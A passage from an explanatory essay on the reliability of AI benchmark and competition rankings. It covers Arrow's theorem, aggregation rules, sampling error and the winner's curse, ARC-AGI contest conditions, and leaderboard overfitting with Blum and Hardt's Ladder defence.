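There are limits to how well a better rule could avoid these problems. They follow from a theorem about elections that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) applies the theorem to AI evaluation by treating the tasks as voters and the systems as candidates.

The theorem covers rules that look only at the order of the systems on each task, and that must produce a complete and consistent ranking whatever those orders are. If there are at least three systems and at least two tasks, no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

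- A system that is ahead of another on every task is also ahead of it overall.
- The overall order of two systems depends only on how each task orders those two.
- No single task always decides the overall order.

Average rank and points by place break the second condition, as the example with D and E showed. A contest that ranks systems by one task alone breaks the third. Pavão calls this the "random dictator" and points out that it is very common, since evaluators who rely on a single score have in effect picked one judge from many.

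Comparing systems in pairs and preferring the one that wins on most tasks meets all three conditions, but it may not produce a ranking. Gordienko and colleagues give an example from the logic questions in the same exam, using three metrics in place of tasks. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. Each model beats one rival and loses to the other, so none ranks first. When they searched combinations of models and metrics, they found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

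The theorem is less damaging than it sounds because it requires a rule to handle every possible combination of orders, while real tasks and metrics tend to follow patterns. In one helpful pattern, the systems can be arranged in a line, say from small and fast to large and accurate, so that each metric ranks one point on the line highest and ranks systems lower the further they are from it in either direction. Majority comparisons then give a consistent order. The three invented programs fit this pattern in the order A, B, C, which is why comparing them in pairs produced no cycle. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics from HELM and found the pattern in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of them, or about 41 percent. Organisers can run the same check on their own data before they choose a rule.

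The mean avoids the theorem because it uses the size of the scores as well as their order. But organisers then have to assume that a point on one task is worth the same as a point on another. Zhang and Hardt note that this is doubtful even when all tasks use the same scale. If progress is easier on one task than on another, the same amount of work raises the mean more on the easier task.

### Varied tasks and stable rankings

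Zhang and Hardt measured how serious the conflict is in practice, which Arrow's theorem does not establish. They studied 18 existing benchmarks, seven that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. For each benchmark, they compared diversity with sensitivity. Diversity is 0 if all tasks rank the systems identically and 1 if the tasks' rankings have nothing in common. Sensitivity is the largest change they could cause in the overall ranking by altering something that ought not to matter.

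For benchmarks that combine rankings, the study added weaker systems. It ranked the top fifth of the systems on their own, then searched the rest for the group whose addition would change this order most. In more than half of these benchmarks, at least one leading system moved at least half the greatest possible distance.

New entrants can't change the order of existing systems on a benchmark that averages scores, so the test for these benchmarks was to replace some of the correct answers with random ones. This brings the systems' scores on a task closer together but should not change their order. In the invented example, making half the answers to tasks 1 and 2 random would shrink A's lead over B on each from 40 points to 20. B would then have the higher mean by two points, even though the order on every task would be unchanged.

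The more diverse benchmarks were also more sensitive. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six very different tasks, had a diversity of 0.82, and the most harmful alteration reversed the order of 54 percent of model pairs. SuperGLUE, a set of eight fairly similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.13, and only 12 percent of pairs changed order. Across the benchmarks that average scores, the correlation between diversity and this measure of sensitivity was 0.96. It was weaker for those that combine rankings, at 0.61, partly because Zhang and Hardt had to fill in missing scores.

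These are worst cases found by deliberate search, so ordinary changes will do less harm. Random answers could also replace up to about 99 percent of a task's answers, which nearly deletes the task, and it seems reasonable for such a task to lose influence. Even when Zhang and Hardt left at least half of the answers intact, though, one model on the Open LLM Leaderboard could move by 45 percent of the possible distance.

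This trade-off is a problem for anyone who wants a broad benchmark with a leaderboard. Volz and Naujoks wanted test cases to include every type of challenge a system will face, but the more varied the challenges are, the more the overall ranking depends on how the scores are combined. An organiser can get a stable ranking by using similar tasks, but the ranking then covers fewer types of challenge.

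### Medical imaging contests under different rules

*Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* (Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 150 competitions held up to 2016, which comprised 549 tasks. The organisers had used 97 different metrics, about half of them for only one task.

Maier-Hein and colleagues then recalculated the results of 56 segmentation tasks from 2015, in which a program marks the parts of a scan that belong to, say, an organ or a tumour. They changed only the rule and kept the same entrants, as a test of Volz and Naujoks's first proposition requires.

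One comparison ranked programs by two versions of the Hausdorff distance, which measures how far a program's outline is from an expert's. The standard version takes the largest gap between the outlines, while the other ignores the most extreme five percent. In one task, the program that came tenth and last under the standard version came first under the other. A program that draws good outlines but leaves an occasional stray speck would be ranked this way, because the standard version is in effect a worst-case rule within each image.

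How organisers combined scores from different images also affected the rankings. They can take the mean or the median, and they can average first and then rank, or rank the programs on each image and then average the ranks. In some tasks nearly every team changed position when the method changed. Maier-Hein and colleagues also found that rankings based on one metric held up better against random variation in the test images when organisers took the mean and then ranked. Pavão recommends average rank for combining scores from unrelated tasks, which often have different scales. Images within one task share a scale, so averaging their scores makes sense.

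The ranking also depended on which expert supplied the correct answers. Four tasks had outlines from more than one expert, which allowed 13 comparisons between pairs of experts. The ranking changed in two of them when the metric was the Dice coefficient, a measure of overlap. It changed in six with the standard Hausdorff distance and in eight with the milder version.

Several contests ignored missing results when they calculated averages, so a team could gain by withholding its answers to difficult cases. Under such a rule, program A in the invented example could leave out tasks 3, 4 and 5 and raise its mean from 64 to 100. Maier-Hein and colleagues calculated that a quarter of the 419 programs that did not win would have come first if they had submitted only their most plausible results. In 9 percent of the tasks, every team could have won this way. These figures are upper limits, because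 a real team would have to guess which of its answers were poor.

Organisers can also distort a ranking by accident. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* cites an analysis of 138 contests which found that the organisers of three had unknowingly used two versions of the same metric, and so counted it twice.

The rule clearly decided who won in many of these tasks. But Maier-Hein and colleagues compared the programs' rankings and not their designs, so their results do not establish that a given rule favours a given kind of method. The test sets were also small, with a median of 20 cases per task across the whole survey, and rankings would probably be steadier with thousands.

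### Entry conditions as part of the rule

A competition's entry conditions can exclude a whole class of systems before anyone calculates a score. The General Video Game AI competition had separate tracks for planning and learning. In the planning tracks, programs could try out actions in a supplied simulator before choosing one. They had one second to prepare and 40 milliseconds for each move. If a program took between 40 and 50 milliseconds, it lost its move, and if it took longer, the organisers disqualified it.

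Perez-Liebana and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator favours methods that plan ahead by simulation. The organisers left it out of the learning track to encourage methods that improve by trial and error. In 2018 they ran a planning program, with its simulator, on the learning track's games for comparison. It scored 41.7, 48.6 and 3.1 on the three test levels of the first game, where the winning entry scored −2, 1 and −1. A studio would therefore learn little from the ranking of a track whose simulator access differs from that of its own programs.

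In a more recent case, one organisation, the ARC Prize, evaluates systems under two sets of conditions. Its ARC-AGI family of tests, devised by the researcher François Chollet, consists of visual puzzles that are new to the system. In ARC-AGI-2, a system must work out from a few examples how to transform a grid of coloured squares. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, places an agent in small games without telling it the rules or the goal.

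The ARC Prize Foundation runs a yearly contest on Kaggle and a separate leaderboard for commercial models. Contest systems run offline on hardware the organisers specify, so a model that its owner offers only over the internet can't take part. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a target of 85 percent accuracy "within the Kaggle efficiency limits". For commercial models, ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* reports cost as a second result, plotting each model's score against its cost per task.

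The 2025 contest attracted 1,455 teams, according to the organisers' technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). NVARC, a team at the chipmaker NVIDIA, submitted the best entry, which solved 24 percent of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.20 per task. The team had fine-tuned a model with four billion parameters, which is very small by commercial standards. The runners-up reached 16.5 and 12.6 percent, according to ARC Prize. The organisers named 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop", after methods that propose an answer, check it and revise it.

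Commercial models were much further ahead. In March 2026, less than five months after the contest closed, The Decoder reported that ARC-AGI-2 was effectively saturated. It attributed this largely to scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it run code and check its work. Someone who saw only the contest ranking would have thought the puzzles were still far from solved.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by the end of 2026, four teams had passed 85 percent on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25 percent, which EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56 percent. Its entry was already leading that track in mid-2026, when ARC Prize described it as a small open model that plays the games by writing and running Python code.

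Hardware limits shaped the engineering of a top-ranked entry described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026). Frieder started from an open language model with 176 billion parameters. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, it would need about 350 gigabytes of memory, but the four graphics cards allowed for ARC-AGI-2 have 96 gigabytes in total. Frieder therefore removed parts of the model, stored much of the rest at three bits per parameter, and trained the compressed version to imitate the original.

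Several agents using this model independently wrote and tested programs to solve each puzzle, and another agent reviewed their answers. For ARC-AGI-3, the agents tried short series of actions and kept files of the rules they had confirmed or ruled out. The system reached 87.22 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in twelve hours, and 75.56 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in nine hours with a single, larger card. These scores come from the public leaderboards, so they are not directly comparable with the winners' results on private tasks. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the performance. But much of the work went into fitting a large model onto small hardware, which a developer with a data centre would have less reason to do.

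Test conditions matter just as much for commercial models. In March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6's score tripled when the company enabled two settings in the software that connects the model to the games. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other condensed old material when the record grew too long. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official conditions.

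The model was the same before and after the conditions changed, so that change must account for the difference, though OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher figure. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent under the organisers' standard conditions, which let a model choose which notes to carry forward. The test cost $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal reports that by December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100 percent with an adapter from its provider.

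Organisers can require every model to use the same connecting software or let each company supply its own. Using the same software makes the comparison fair in one sense, but it penalises models designed to work with something else. If each company supplies its own, the test ranks combinations of model and software, which is closer to what customers buy but gives less information about the models themselves. Benchmarks that award no prize also require this choice, so entry conditions are not a fault unique to competitions.

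The 2026 contest also used a rule that avoids some of the problems with rankings. The top score on ARC-AGI-2 won the grand prize, but all four teams that scored above 85 percent shared a $150,000 bonus pool. Whether a team passes a fixed threshold doesn't depend on who else entered, whereas a team's place in the video game contest's points table did.

### The case for a stated rule

Supporters of competitions can answer much of this by pointing out that organisers have to choose a rule, and that if they publish it, anyone can inspect it and recalculate the results under a different one. Maier-Hein and colleagues could do their study because the contests had definite rules to vary. People who read a table without a ranking also need a rule to reach a decision, but they seldom write it down. They may average the columns by eye or look only at the test they know best.

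An unranked table also gives developers more freedom in how they advertise their results. The maker of program A could truthfully claim the best average, the maker of B could say it beats every rival, and the maker of C could point to the best result on its weakest task. Each would have chosen a rule after seeing the scores. A contest that fixes its rule beforehand prevents this, at least for the official result.

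This defence works only if organisers state their rules, and in medical imaging many did not. Maier-Hein and colleagues found that organisers explained how they calculated the ranks for 36 percent of tasks and justified the metric for 23 percent. For 8 percent of the tasks that combined several metrics into one ranking, organisers did not say how they combined them. For 82 percent of all tasks, they did not say how they handled missing results. Maier-Hein and colleagues asked organisers to publish the complete design before a contest starts, and also wondered whether contests should generally announce a winner.

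A published rule can still be wrong for a particular user. A hospital that must avoid a serious error on any patient needs the scores for individual cases. A ranking by mean score is of little use to it, however well the organisers document the rule.

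## How much of a ranking is chance

Even if everyone accepts a contest's ranking rule, the winner may depend on which test cases the organisers happened to collect. Another set of the same size and kind would give each entrant a slightly different score, and a different entrant might come first.

### The error in a single score

A program that answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly scores 80 percent. What a user wants to know is its true accuracy, the share it would answer correctly over all questions of that kind. The score may be too high or too low, because the test may happen to contain unusually many questions that suit the program, or unusually few. The standard error measures the typical size of this sampling error. For a program with true accuracy p and a test of n independently drawn cases, it is

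√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a program with a true accuracy of 80 percent, the standard error on a test of 1,000 cases is about 1.26 percentage points. In roughly 95 of every 100 tests of this size, the score will fall within 2.5 points of the true accuracy. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases. Pavão passes on a rule of thumb that a test should be large enough for the best program to make about 100 mistakes. This requires 500 cases if the program is wrong 20 percent of the time, but 10,000 if it is wrong 1 percent of the time.

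### The winner's curse

The top score in a contest tends to overstate the winner's true accuracy. Sampling error is about as likely to raise a given program's score as to lower it, but a program is more likely to come first if the error raised its score. This overstatement is called the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the value of the item.

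Suppose 100 entrants, all with a true accuracy of exactly 80 percent, compete on 1,000 test cases. If their errors are independent, the highest score will average about 83.2 percent, roughly 2.5 standard errors above the true value, and the lowest will be about 77 percent. The leaderboard will then show a spread of about six points between programs of equal ability, even if nobody cheats and each team submits only once. On a new test of the same kind, the winner's expected score would be 80 percent.

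The number of test cases affects the winning score more than the number of entrants does. The expected winning score rises only from about 82 percent with ten entrants to about 84 percent with 1,000. With 100 entrants and 10,000 test cases, it is about 81 percent.

Chance can also keep the best program from ranking first. If one entrant has a true accuracy of 82 percent and the other 99 have 80, it will win only about one contest in five when the test has 1,000 cases, but nearly every contest when the test has 10,000.

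Organisers pick one program from many in the hope that it will do well on new tasks, and the more entrants they attract, the greater the risk of picking one that was lucky. Pavão calls this "organizer overfitting". Organisers can reduce the risk by using the first phase of a contest as a filter, so that fewer programs compete on the final test data. Prize money can depend on very small differences. In a contest on detecting wheat heads in photographs, the top three shared $15,000, and third place scored only 0.0001 higher than fourth. Pavão notes that contest rules often state that chance plays no role, partly because many countries regulate gambling strictly.

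### Why similar entrants reduce the effect

Entrants' errors in a real contest are correlated because everyone faces the same test cases. If the cases are unusually hard, all the scores fall together and the order may not change. Entrants also tend to use similar methods, so they often fail on the same cases. Chance can therefore affect the ranking only through the errors they don't share.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured how similar the errors of 66 ImageNet models were. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of the images. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 62 percent. The difference implies a correlation of about 0.6 between two models' errors. When every pair of entrants has the same correlation r, the winner's expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − r), which is 0.63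 here. In the example with 100 equal entrants, the expected winning score falls from 83.2 to about 82.

ImageNet's test set is also large, with 50,000 images. Mania and colleagues calculated that, even without allowing for similarity between models, researchers could test 257,397 models of typical accuracy on it and still be 95 percent sure that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. This assumes that nobody used earlier test results to design later models.

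But entrants that share most of their methods probably differ little in true ability, so the winning score may be nearly right even when the choice of winner is close to arbitrary.

### Resampling the results of 17 contests

Fawcett, Vallati and colleagues (2023), in *Competitions in AI*, studied how much rankings in real competitions depend on the choice of test cases. They used 17 tracks: six from the 2016 SAT Competition, three from the 2014 International Planning Competition and eight from the 2015 ImageNet challenge. SAT solvers are programs that determine whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Planning programs look for a series of actions that leads to a goal.

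They first removed one test case at a time and recalculated the ranking. In the main SAT track, 164 of the 500 removals changed the ranking, and 36 of those changed the order of the top three. In a planning track that rewarded speed, 62 of the 280 removals changed which programs were in the top three.

They then used the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate how much results would vary if someone repeated the data collection. For the main SAT track, they drew 500 cases at random from the original 500, putting each one back before the next draw, so some cases appeared several times and others not at all. They scored all the solvers on this new set by the official rule, and repeated the process 10,000 times. No solver had to run again, because the contest had already recorded its result on every case.

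The official winner, MapleCOMSPS_DRUP, came first in 38.16 percent of these resamples, and the runner-up in 29.66 percent. Of the 29 solvers, 16 came first at least once.

### Grouping systems that tie

Fawcett and colleagues used the resamples to build a ranking that groups systems together when there isn't enough evidence to tell which is better.

1. Find the system that came first in the most resamples, and call it the reference.
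2. For each rival, calculate the share of resamples in which the reference did no better than that rival. This share serves as a p-value, and a small one is evidence that the reference really is better.
3. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest. With m rivals, compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on up to 0.05.
4. Stop at the first p-value that is not below its threshold. That rival and all those after it tie with the reference.
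5. Remove this group and repeat the procedure with the remaining systems.

Steps 3 and 4 are the Holm-Bonferroni correction. Without it, 28 independent comparisons with a 5 percent risk each would have a 76 percent risk of at least one false difference. (The paper prints the inequality backwards, but its explanation makes the intended rule clear.) Suppose three rivals have p-values of 0.004, 0.03 and 0.2. Their thresholds are 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The first rival is significantly worse than the reference, but the second misses its threshold, so the second and third both tie with the reference for first place.

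In the main SAT track, 17 of the 29 solvers tied for first. They may still differ in quality, because a tie here means only that the test did not detect a difference between them. Each group also depends on the reference used to form it, so the last solver in one group may be hard to distinguish from the first in the next.

The bootstrap probably makes the rankings look more stable than they are, because it treats an observed lead as the true one. If two systems are equally good, the one that happened to finish ahead will also finish ahead in about 75 percent of resamples on average, although each would have an even chance of winning a new contest. In simulations reported in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), bootstrap intervals for a system's rank contained the true rank about 98 percent of the time when no systems were equal, but only 66 percent of the time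 when some were. Intervals based on comparing systems in pairs remained reliable in both cases.

### Stable and unstable contests

The other tracks varied a good deal. The test cases in the ImageNet rows below are categories of image.

| Track | Entrants | Test cases | Single removals that change the ranking | Systems in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, main | 29 | 500 | 164 | 17 |
| SAT, agile | 26 | 5,000 | 30 | 1 |
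| Planning, best plan found | 20 | 280 | 45 | 2 |
| Planning, optimal plans only | 17 | 280 | 71 | 1 |
| ImageNet classification, supplied data | 62 | 1,000 | 145 | 3 |
| ImageNet detection, supplied data | 39 | 200 | 32 | 1 |

In four of the eight ImageNet tracks, the top three entrants each fell into a separate group. Removing a category often changed the order lower down but rarely affected the leaders. In the track for locating objects with supplied data, for example, 423 of the 1,000 removals changed the ranking, but none affected the top ten.

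The number of test cases is part of the explanation. The agile SAT track had ten times as many as the main track, and it had a clear winner. But the ImageNet detection track had just 200 categories and still separated its top three. Each category score was an average over many images, so it contained less noise than a solver's result on one formula. The gaps between the leaders also matter, since a big enough lead will remain under almost any resampling.

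The number of entrants and their similarity probably matter too. Of the 17 solvers that tied in the main SAT track, six have "glucose" in their names, which suggests they are versions of one program. Some of the ImageNet tracks with clear results had only four entrants, which makes a close finish less likely.

All these results assume that the test cases resemble a random sample from some larger population, which is questionable when organisers choose them by hand. In the planning contest, which had 20 problems from each of 14 subject areas, Fawcett and colleagues kept those numbers fixed when they resampled. When they let the numbers vary, some programs ended up in a higher group than rivals that had officially beaten them.

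The SAT Competition didn't need to award 17 gold medals, because a contest can give its prize to the top scorer on the day, as a race does. But winning doesn't show that a solver is the best one for other problems of the same kind.

### The dispute over medical imaging

The radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner was more critical in *AI competitions don't produce useful models* (2019), a blog post about a new contest on detecting bleeding in brain scans. The post starts with a coin that someone claims is magic. The coin passes the test if it lands heads at least eight times in ten tosses, which a fair coin does about 5 percent of the time. If 100 people each test a fair coin once, about five will think they have found a magic one. In the same way, a contest with many teams can produce a lucky winner even if each team may submit only once.

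A better program is like a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. That coin has only a 17 percent chance of passing the test, while the chance that at least one of 99 fair coins will pass is over 99 percent.

Oakden-Rayner examined the ranking in a contest on outlining collapsed lungs in X-rays. The top two teams differed by 0.0014 on a scale from 0 to 1. According to a sample-size calculator, establishing such a difference would take 920,000 cases, but the contest had 3,200. After a correction for 500 submissions, the requirement rose to 2.6 million, and the highest-ranked entry that was significantly worse than the winner was in 192nd place. Oakden-Rayner concluded that contests are good for publicity, finding talent and building a community, but not for developing useful models.

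Critics objected to the statistics, and Oakden-Rayner conceded that they were only illustrative. One problem is that all the teams worked on the same images, so a proper analysis would compare their results image by image and need fewer cases. The ranking of the top two would still be unsupported, though, because even a tenth as many cases would be 92,000.

*Machine learning for medical imaging* examines eight Kaggle contests. It compares the winner's lead over a program at the edge of the top 10 percent with how much programs' results shifted between the public and private test sets. The shift, which reflects noise in the evaluation, was often larger than the winner's lead.

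A stronger objection is that a model can be useful without being the best. If 191 programs are statistically indistinguishable, they could all be good or all be bad. *A real-world demonstration of machine learning generalizability* reports on a model trained on 21,784 scans from the dataset for the brain-bleeding contest. Researchers tested it on all 5,965 unenhanced head scans that one hospital's emergency department performed in 2019. Its AUC, the chance that it gives a scan with bleeding a higher score than one without, was 95.4 percent, compared with 98.4 percent on the original test data. The share of bleeds it missed rose from 1.2 to 8.7 percent. That is a serious loss, but the model had clearly learned something that carried over to the hospital's patients. The study didn't test the contest's ranking, so it doesn't establish that the winning entry was better than the others.

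Oakden-Rayner also suggested that progress on ImageNet in the mid-2010s was "crowdsourced overfitting". Chance alone probably does not explain most of that progress, given the 50,000 test images and the calculation by Mania and colleagues. Oakden-Rayner later clarified that contests can produce useful designs, even if the winning model is not ready for use.

### Error bars for language models

Benchmark scores, like contest scores, have sampling error that a leaderboard's ranking hides. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the winner's curse on 14 benchmarks, most of them for language models and the agents built on them. One was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks on which 173 systems had results in February 2026.

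They used a version of the bootstrap that draws fewer tasks (here 268) than the benchmark contains. Smaller samples are noisier, so tiny observed leads no longer decide the order, which reduces the problem with ties. For each resample, they took the winner's score and subtracted its score on the full benchmark. They then averaged these differences and scaled the average down to the noise level of 500 tasks.

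Two systems shared the lead with 79.2 percent, and the correction lowered both to 78.3. If all 173 systems had been equally good, with independent errors, the top score would have been almost five points too high. The actual figure is only 0.9 points because most of the systems were not close to the top and all of them attempted the same tasks. That is still large compared with the usual margin of victory. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues placed 13 systems in the top tier.

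The correction was largest on small benchmarks. On a 50-task test of following instructions, the correction took 3.86 points off the leader's score, and 19 of the 81 models shared the top tier. To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark in half at random, chose the leader on one half and scored it again on the other. The leader's original score was too high by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 points after it.

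A small error bar can be misleading if it measures the wrong kind of uncertainty. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) studied 15 models on MMLU, an exam with 57 subjects, using 100 questions per subject and 100 ways of wording the instructions. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, each model had a clearly distinct rank. But the ranks overlapped when they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of possible subjects, and three different models could have been fourth. The second analysis is closer to what most readers want to know, because it covers how the models would rank on new subjects and not just on this exam.

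A language model's score can also change between runs by more than the reported gap between two models, as Chandrahas (2026) points out in *evalci*, a paper introducing software for such comparisons. Chandrahas also reanalysed published MMLU results for nine models and, after correcting for the 36 possible pairs, found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

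A full table published with no winner still has sampling error, and its scores for separate categories are less certain than the overall average. If a benchmark divides 1,000 cases equally among ten categories, an 80 percent score in one category has a standard error of 4 points. A games studio that picks the highest score in the column for its own type of game is also choosing a winner, using a smaller and noisier test.

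## Overfitting through repeated submissions

Every score on a contest leaderboard gives a little information about the hidden answers. A team that can submit repeatedly can use earlier scores to decide what to submit next, and so fit its program to a test set it has never seen. Researchers call this adaptive overfitting. A team that submits only once may still score well by luck, but it has no earlier scores to guide it.

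### Learning hidden answers from scores

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrated the danger with an attack that involves no machine learning. Their example has 12,000 yes-or-no questions. The public leaderboard reports the score on 4,000 of them, and the other 8,000 serve as an independent test. The attack works even though the attacker doesn't know which questions are in which set.

1. Submit many files of random answers.
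2. Keep the files that score at least 50 percent and discard the rest.
3. For each question, take the majority answer among the kept files, and submit the result.

On average, a kept file's random answers happen to match the hidden answers on about 50.6 percent of the public questions. Every kept file tends to have this tiny advantage, while the errors are scattered at random. A majority vote therefore strengthens the advantage and cancels much of the error. The table gives the expected percentage of correct answers.

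| Random files submitted | Best single file, public questions | Majority vote, public questions | Majority vote, other 8,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52 | 54 | 50 |
| 500 | 52 | 58 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 53 | 61 | 50 |
| 5,000 | 53 | 74 | 50 |

After 1,000 files, the leaderboard shows 61 percent for a set of answers that is no better than coin tosses on any other question.

The best single file is much less misleading, because nobody used its score to build another submission. Its lead is only the winner's curse. In one-off testing of this kind, where all the programs exist before anyone sees a score, the chance that at least one of k scores is wrong by more than ε on a test of n cases is at most

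2k · exp(−2ε²n)

With 1,000 programs and 4,000 cases, we can be 95 percent sure that every score is within 3.6 percentage points of its true value. With a million programs, the margin rises only to 4.7 points. It grows slowly because it is roughly proportional to √(log k / n), where k is the number of programs and n the number of cases.

The guarantee fails when later submissions depend on earlier scores. Under the majority-vote attack, the error grows roughly as √(k/n) for k submissions and n test examples, so four times as many submissions double the error.

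Contest rules slow the attack, since submitting 1,000 files at five a day would take 200 days. The attack also requires fairly precise scores. Blum and Hardt's proof covers rounding errors of up to 1/√n, which is about 1.6 points here, and Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places at the time.

Real entrants do something milder, such as adjusting a setting, checking the leaderboard and keeping the change if the score went up. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest in which almost 2,000 participants tried to detect signs of the Higgs boson. A team led by Lubos Motl adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to improve its public score. It reached first place on the public leaderboard but came eighth on the private one.

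### The Ladder algorithm

A private leaderboard protects the final result, but the public leaderboard remains unreliable. Blum and Hardt proposed releasing less information. Their algorithm, the Ladder, needs only a margin η, which the organisers choose in advance.

1. Score the new submission on the hidden answers.
2. Compare it with the best score reported to that team so far.
3. If it is better by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and report it as the new best.
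4. Otherwise, report the old best score again.

Suppose η is one percentage point and a team's reported best is 80 percent. A submission that scores 80.6 doesn't exceed 81, so the team sees 80 again, while one that scores 81.3 does, and the team sees 81. An attacker using the majority-vote method gains very little from such a leaderboard, because each random file that raises the best score makes it harder for the next one to do so, and the attacker learns nothing about the files that fail.

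The proof turns this idea into a count. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a team can see at most about 1/η improvements, however often it submits. Everything it has learned can be summarised by when those improvements came and what the new scores were. There are few enough of these possible histories for the guarantee for one-off testing to cover every program the team might submit in any of them. Blum and Hardt define leaderboard error as the largest gap, at any point in the contest, between the reported best score and the true score of the best program so far. With a suitable margin, it is very likely to be no more than a constant times

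(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

The number of submissions appears only inside a logarithm in the Ladder's error bound. Blum and Hardt proved that no method can guarantee an error smaller than a constant times √(log k / n), so the Ladder is not far from the best possible.

The Ladder's guarantee is weak for small tests. With 4,000 cases and 1,000 submissions, it allows an error of about 22 points at 95 percent confidence, even with the best choice of margin, and reducing this to 3.5 points takes about a million cases. The Ladder did far better in the paper's simulated attack, where its error was about what luck alone would produce.

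One version of the Ladder sets its own margin. It reports a new score only if the improvement is larger than one standard error, calculated by comparing the two submissions case by case. Replaying 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality with this version hardly changed the rankings. In the private top ten, only sixth and eighth place swapped. This shows that the Ladder does little harm in an ordinary contest, but not that it helps, because there had been little overfitting in that contest. The entrants had also made their submissions under the old rules, and might have worked differently under the Ladder.

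The method's drawback is that entrants get much less feedback. A team that sees its old score again can't tell whether its new program is slightly better or much worse. Several small improvements can go unreported until together they exceed the margin. The Ladder accurately estimates the best score so far but gives no estimate for the other submissions. Blum and Hardt chose this weaker goal because earlier work had shown, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, that no efficient method can accurately score many more than n² submissions when each may depend on the last.

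The Ladder also assumes that each team has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test set must grow in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant controls. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports another weakness, which causes severe overfitting when the test set is small.

### What happened in 120 Kaggle contests

Adaptive overfitting is clearly possible, but that doesn't show how common it is in ordinary work. In 2019, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues used Kaggle's records to investigate this in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. Kaggle usually splits its test data at random between the public and private leaderboards, so a program that has overfit to the public part should score higher there than on the private part.

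"A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning" examined 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each, 34 of which used accuracy as the metric. In most of these 34, accuracy on the public and private test sets differed by less than two percentage points on average, and either score was about as likely to be the higher one. The contest with the most submissions had 35,247, and its public and private scores were still very close.

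Five of the accuracy contests had larger gaps, and all five had unusual data:

- In a contest on recognising surfaces from robot data, the organisers had not split the test set purely at random.
- Another contest had about 4,000 test cases, but they were brain recordings from just seven people.
- One had a public test set of only 90 cases.
- The last two had private test sets of 209 and 100 cases.

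The results were less clear among the top 10 percent of submissions, which had probably adapted most to the public data. This group's public scores were about one point too high in a contest on predicting insurance purchases and too low by a similar amount in a speech recognition contest.

Roelofs and colleagues also calculated how large the gaps would be if chance alone decided which of a program's mistakes fell in each part. In most of the four busiest accuracy contests, large gaps were more common than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions, so some mild overfitting probably occurred. But these contests had very large test sets, where even a tiny difference is statistically detectable. Results were similar in the other 86 contests, which used different metrics, though the data did not allow the same calculation. Roelofs and colleagues suggested 10,000 test cases as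 a reasonable minimum.

They also questioned whether limits on reusing test data make machine learning more reliable. Their data can't settle this, because Kaggle restricted how often teams could submit. Entrants also knew that the private leaderboard would decide the winner, which gave them good reason not to tune their models too closely to the public score. The study shows that overfitting was usually small under these rules, but it would be risky to assume the same for a leaderboard without submission limits or a private test. Even on Kaggle, some entrants overfit to the public leaderboards, which is why *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on old Kaggle contests, compares them with the private ones.

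### New test images for old benchmarks

ImageNet had no private leaderboard to expose overfitting at the end, and researchers had developed and tested models on the same public images for nearly a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) therefore built a new test set of 10,000 images for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, collecting photographs from the same website and a similar period and giving paid workers the same type of labelling task. They did the same on a smaller scale for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten categories such as frogs and trucks.

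Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9 to 72.2 percent. This looks like the result of years of overfitting, but there are three possible reasons for such a drop:

- Chance may have made the new sample of images harder.
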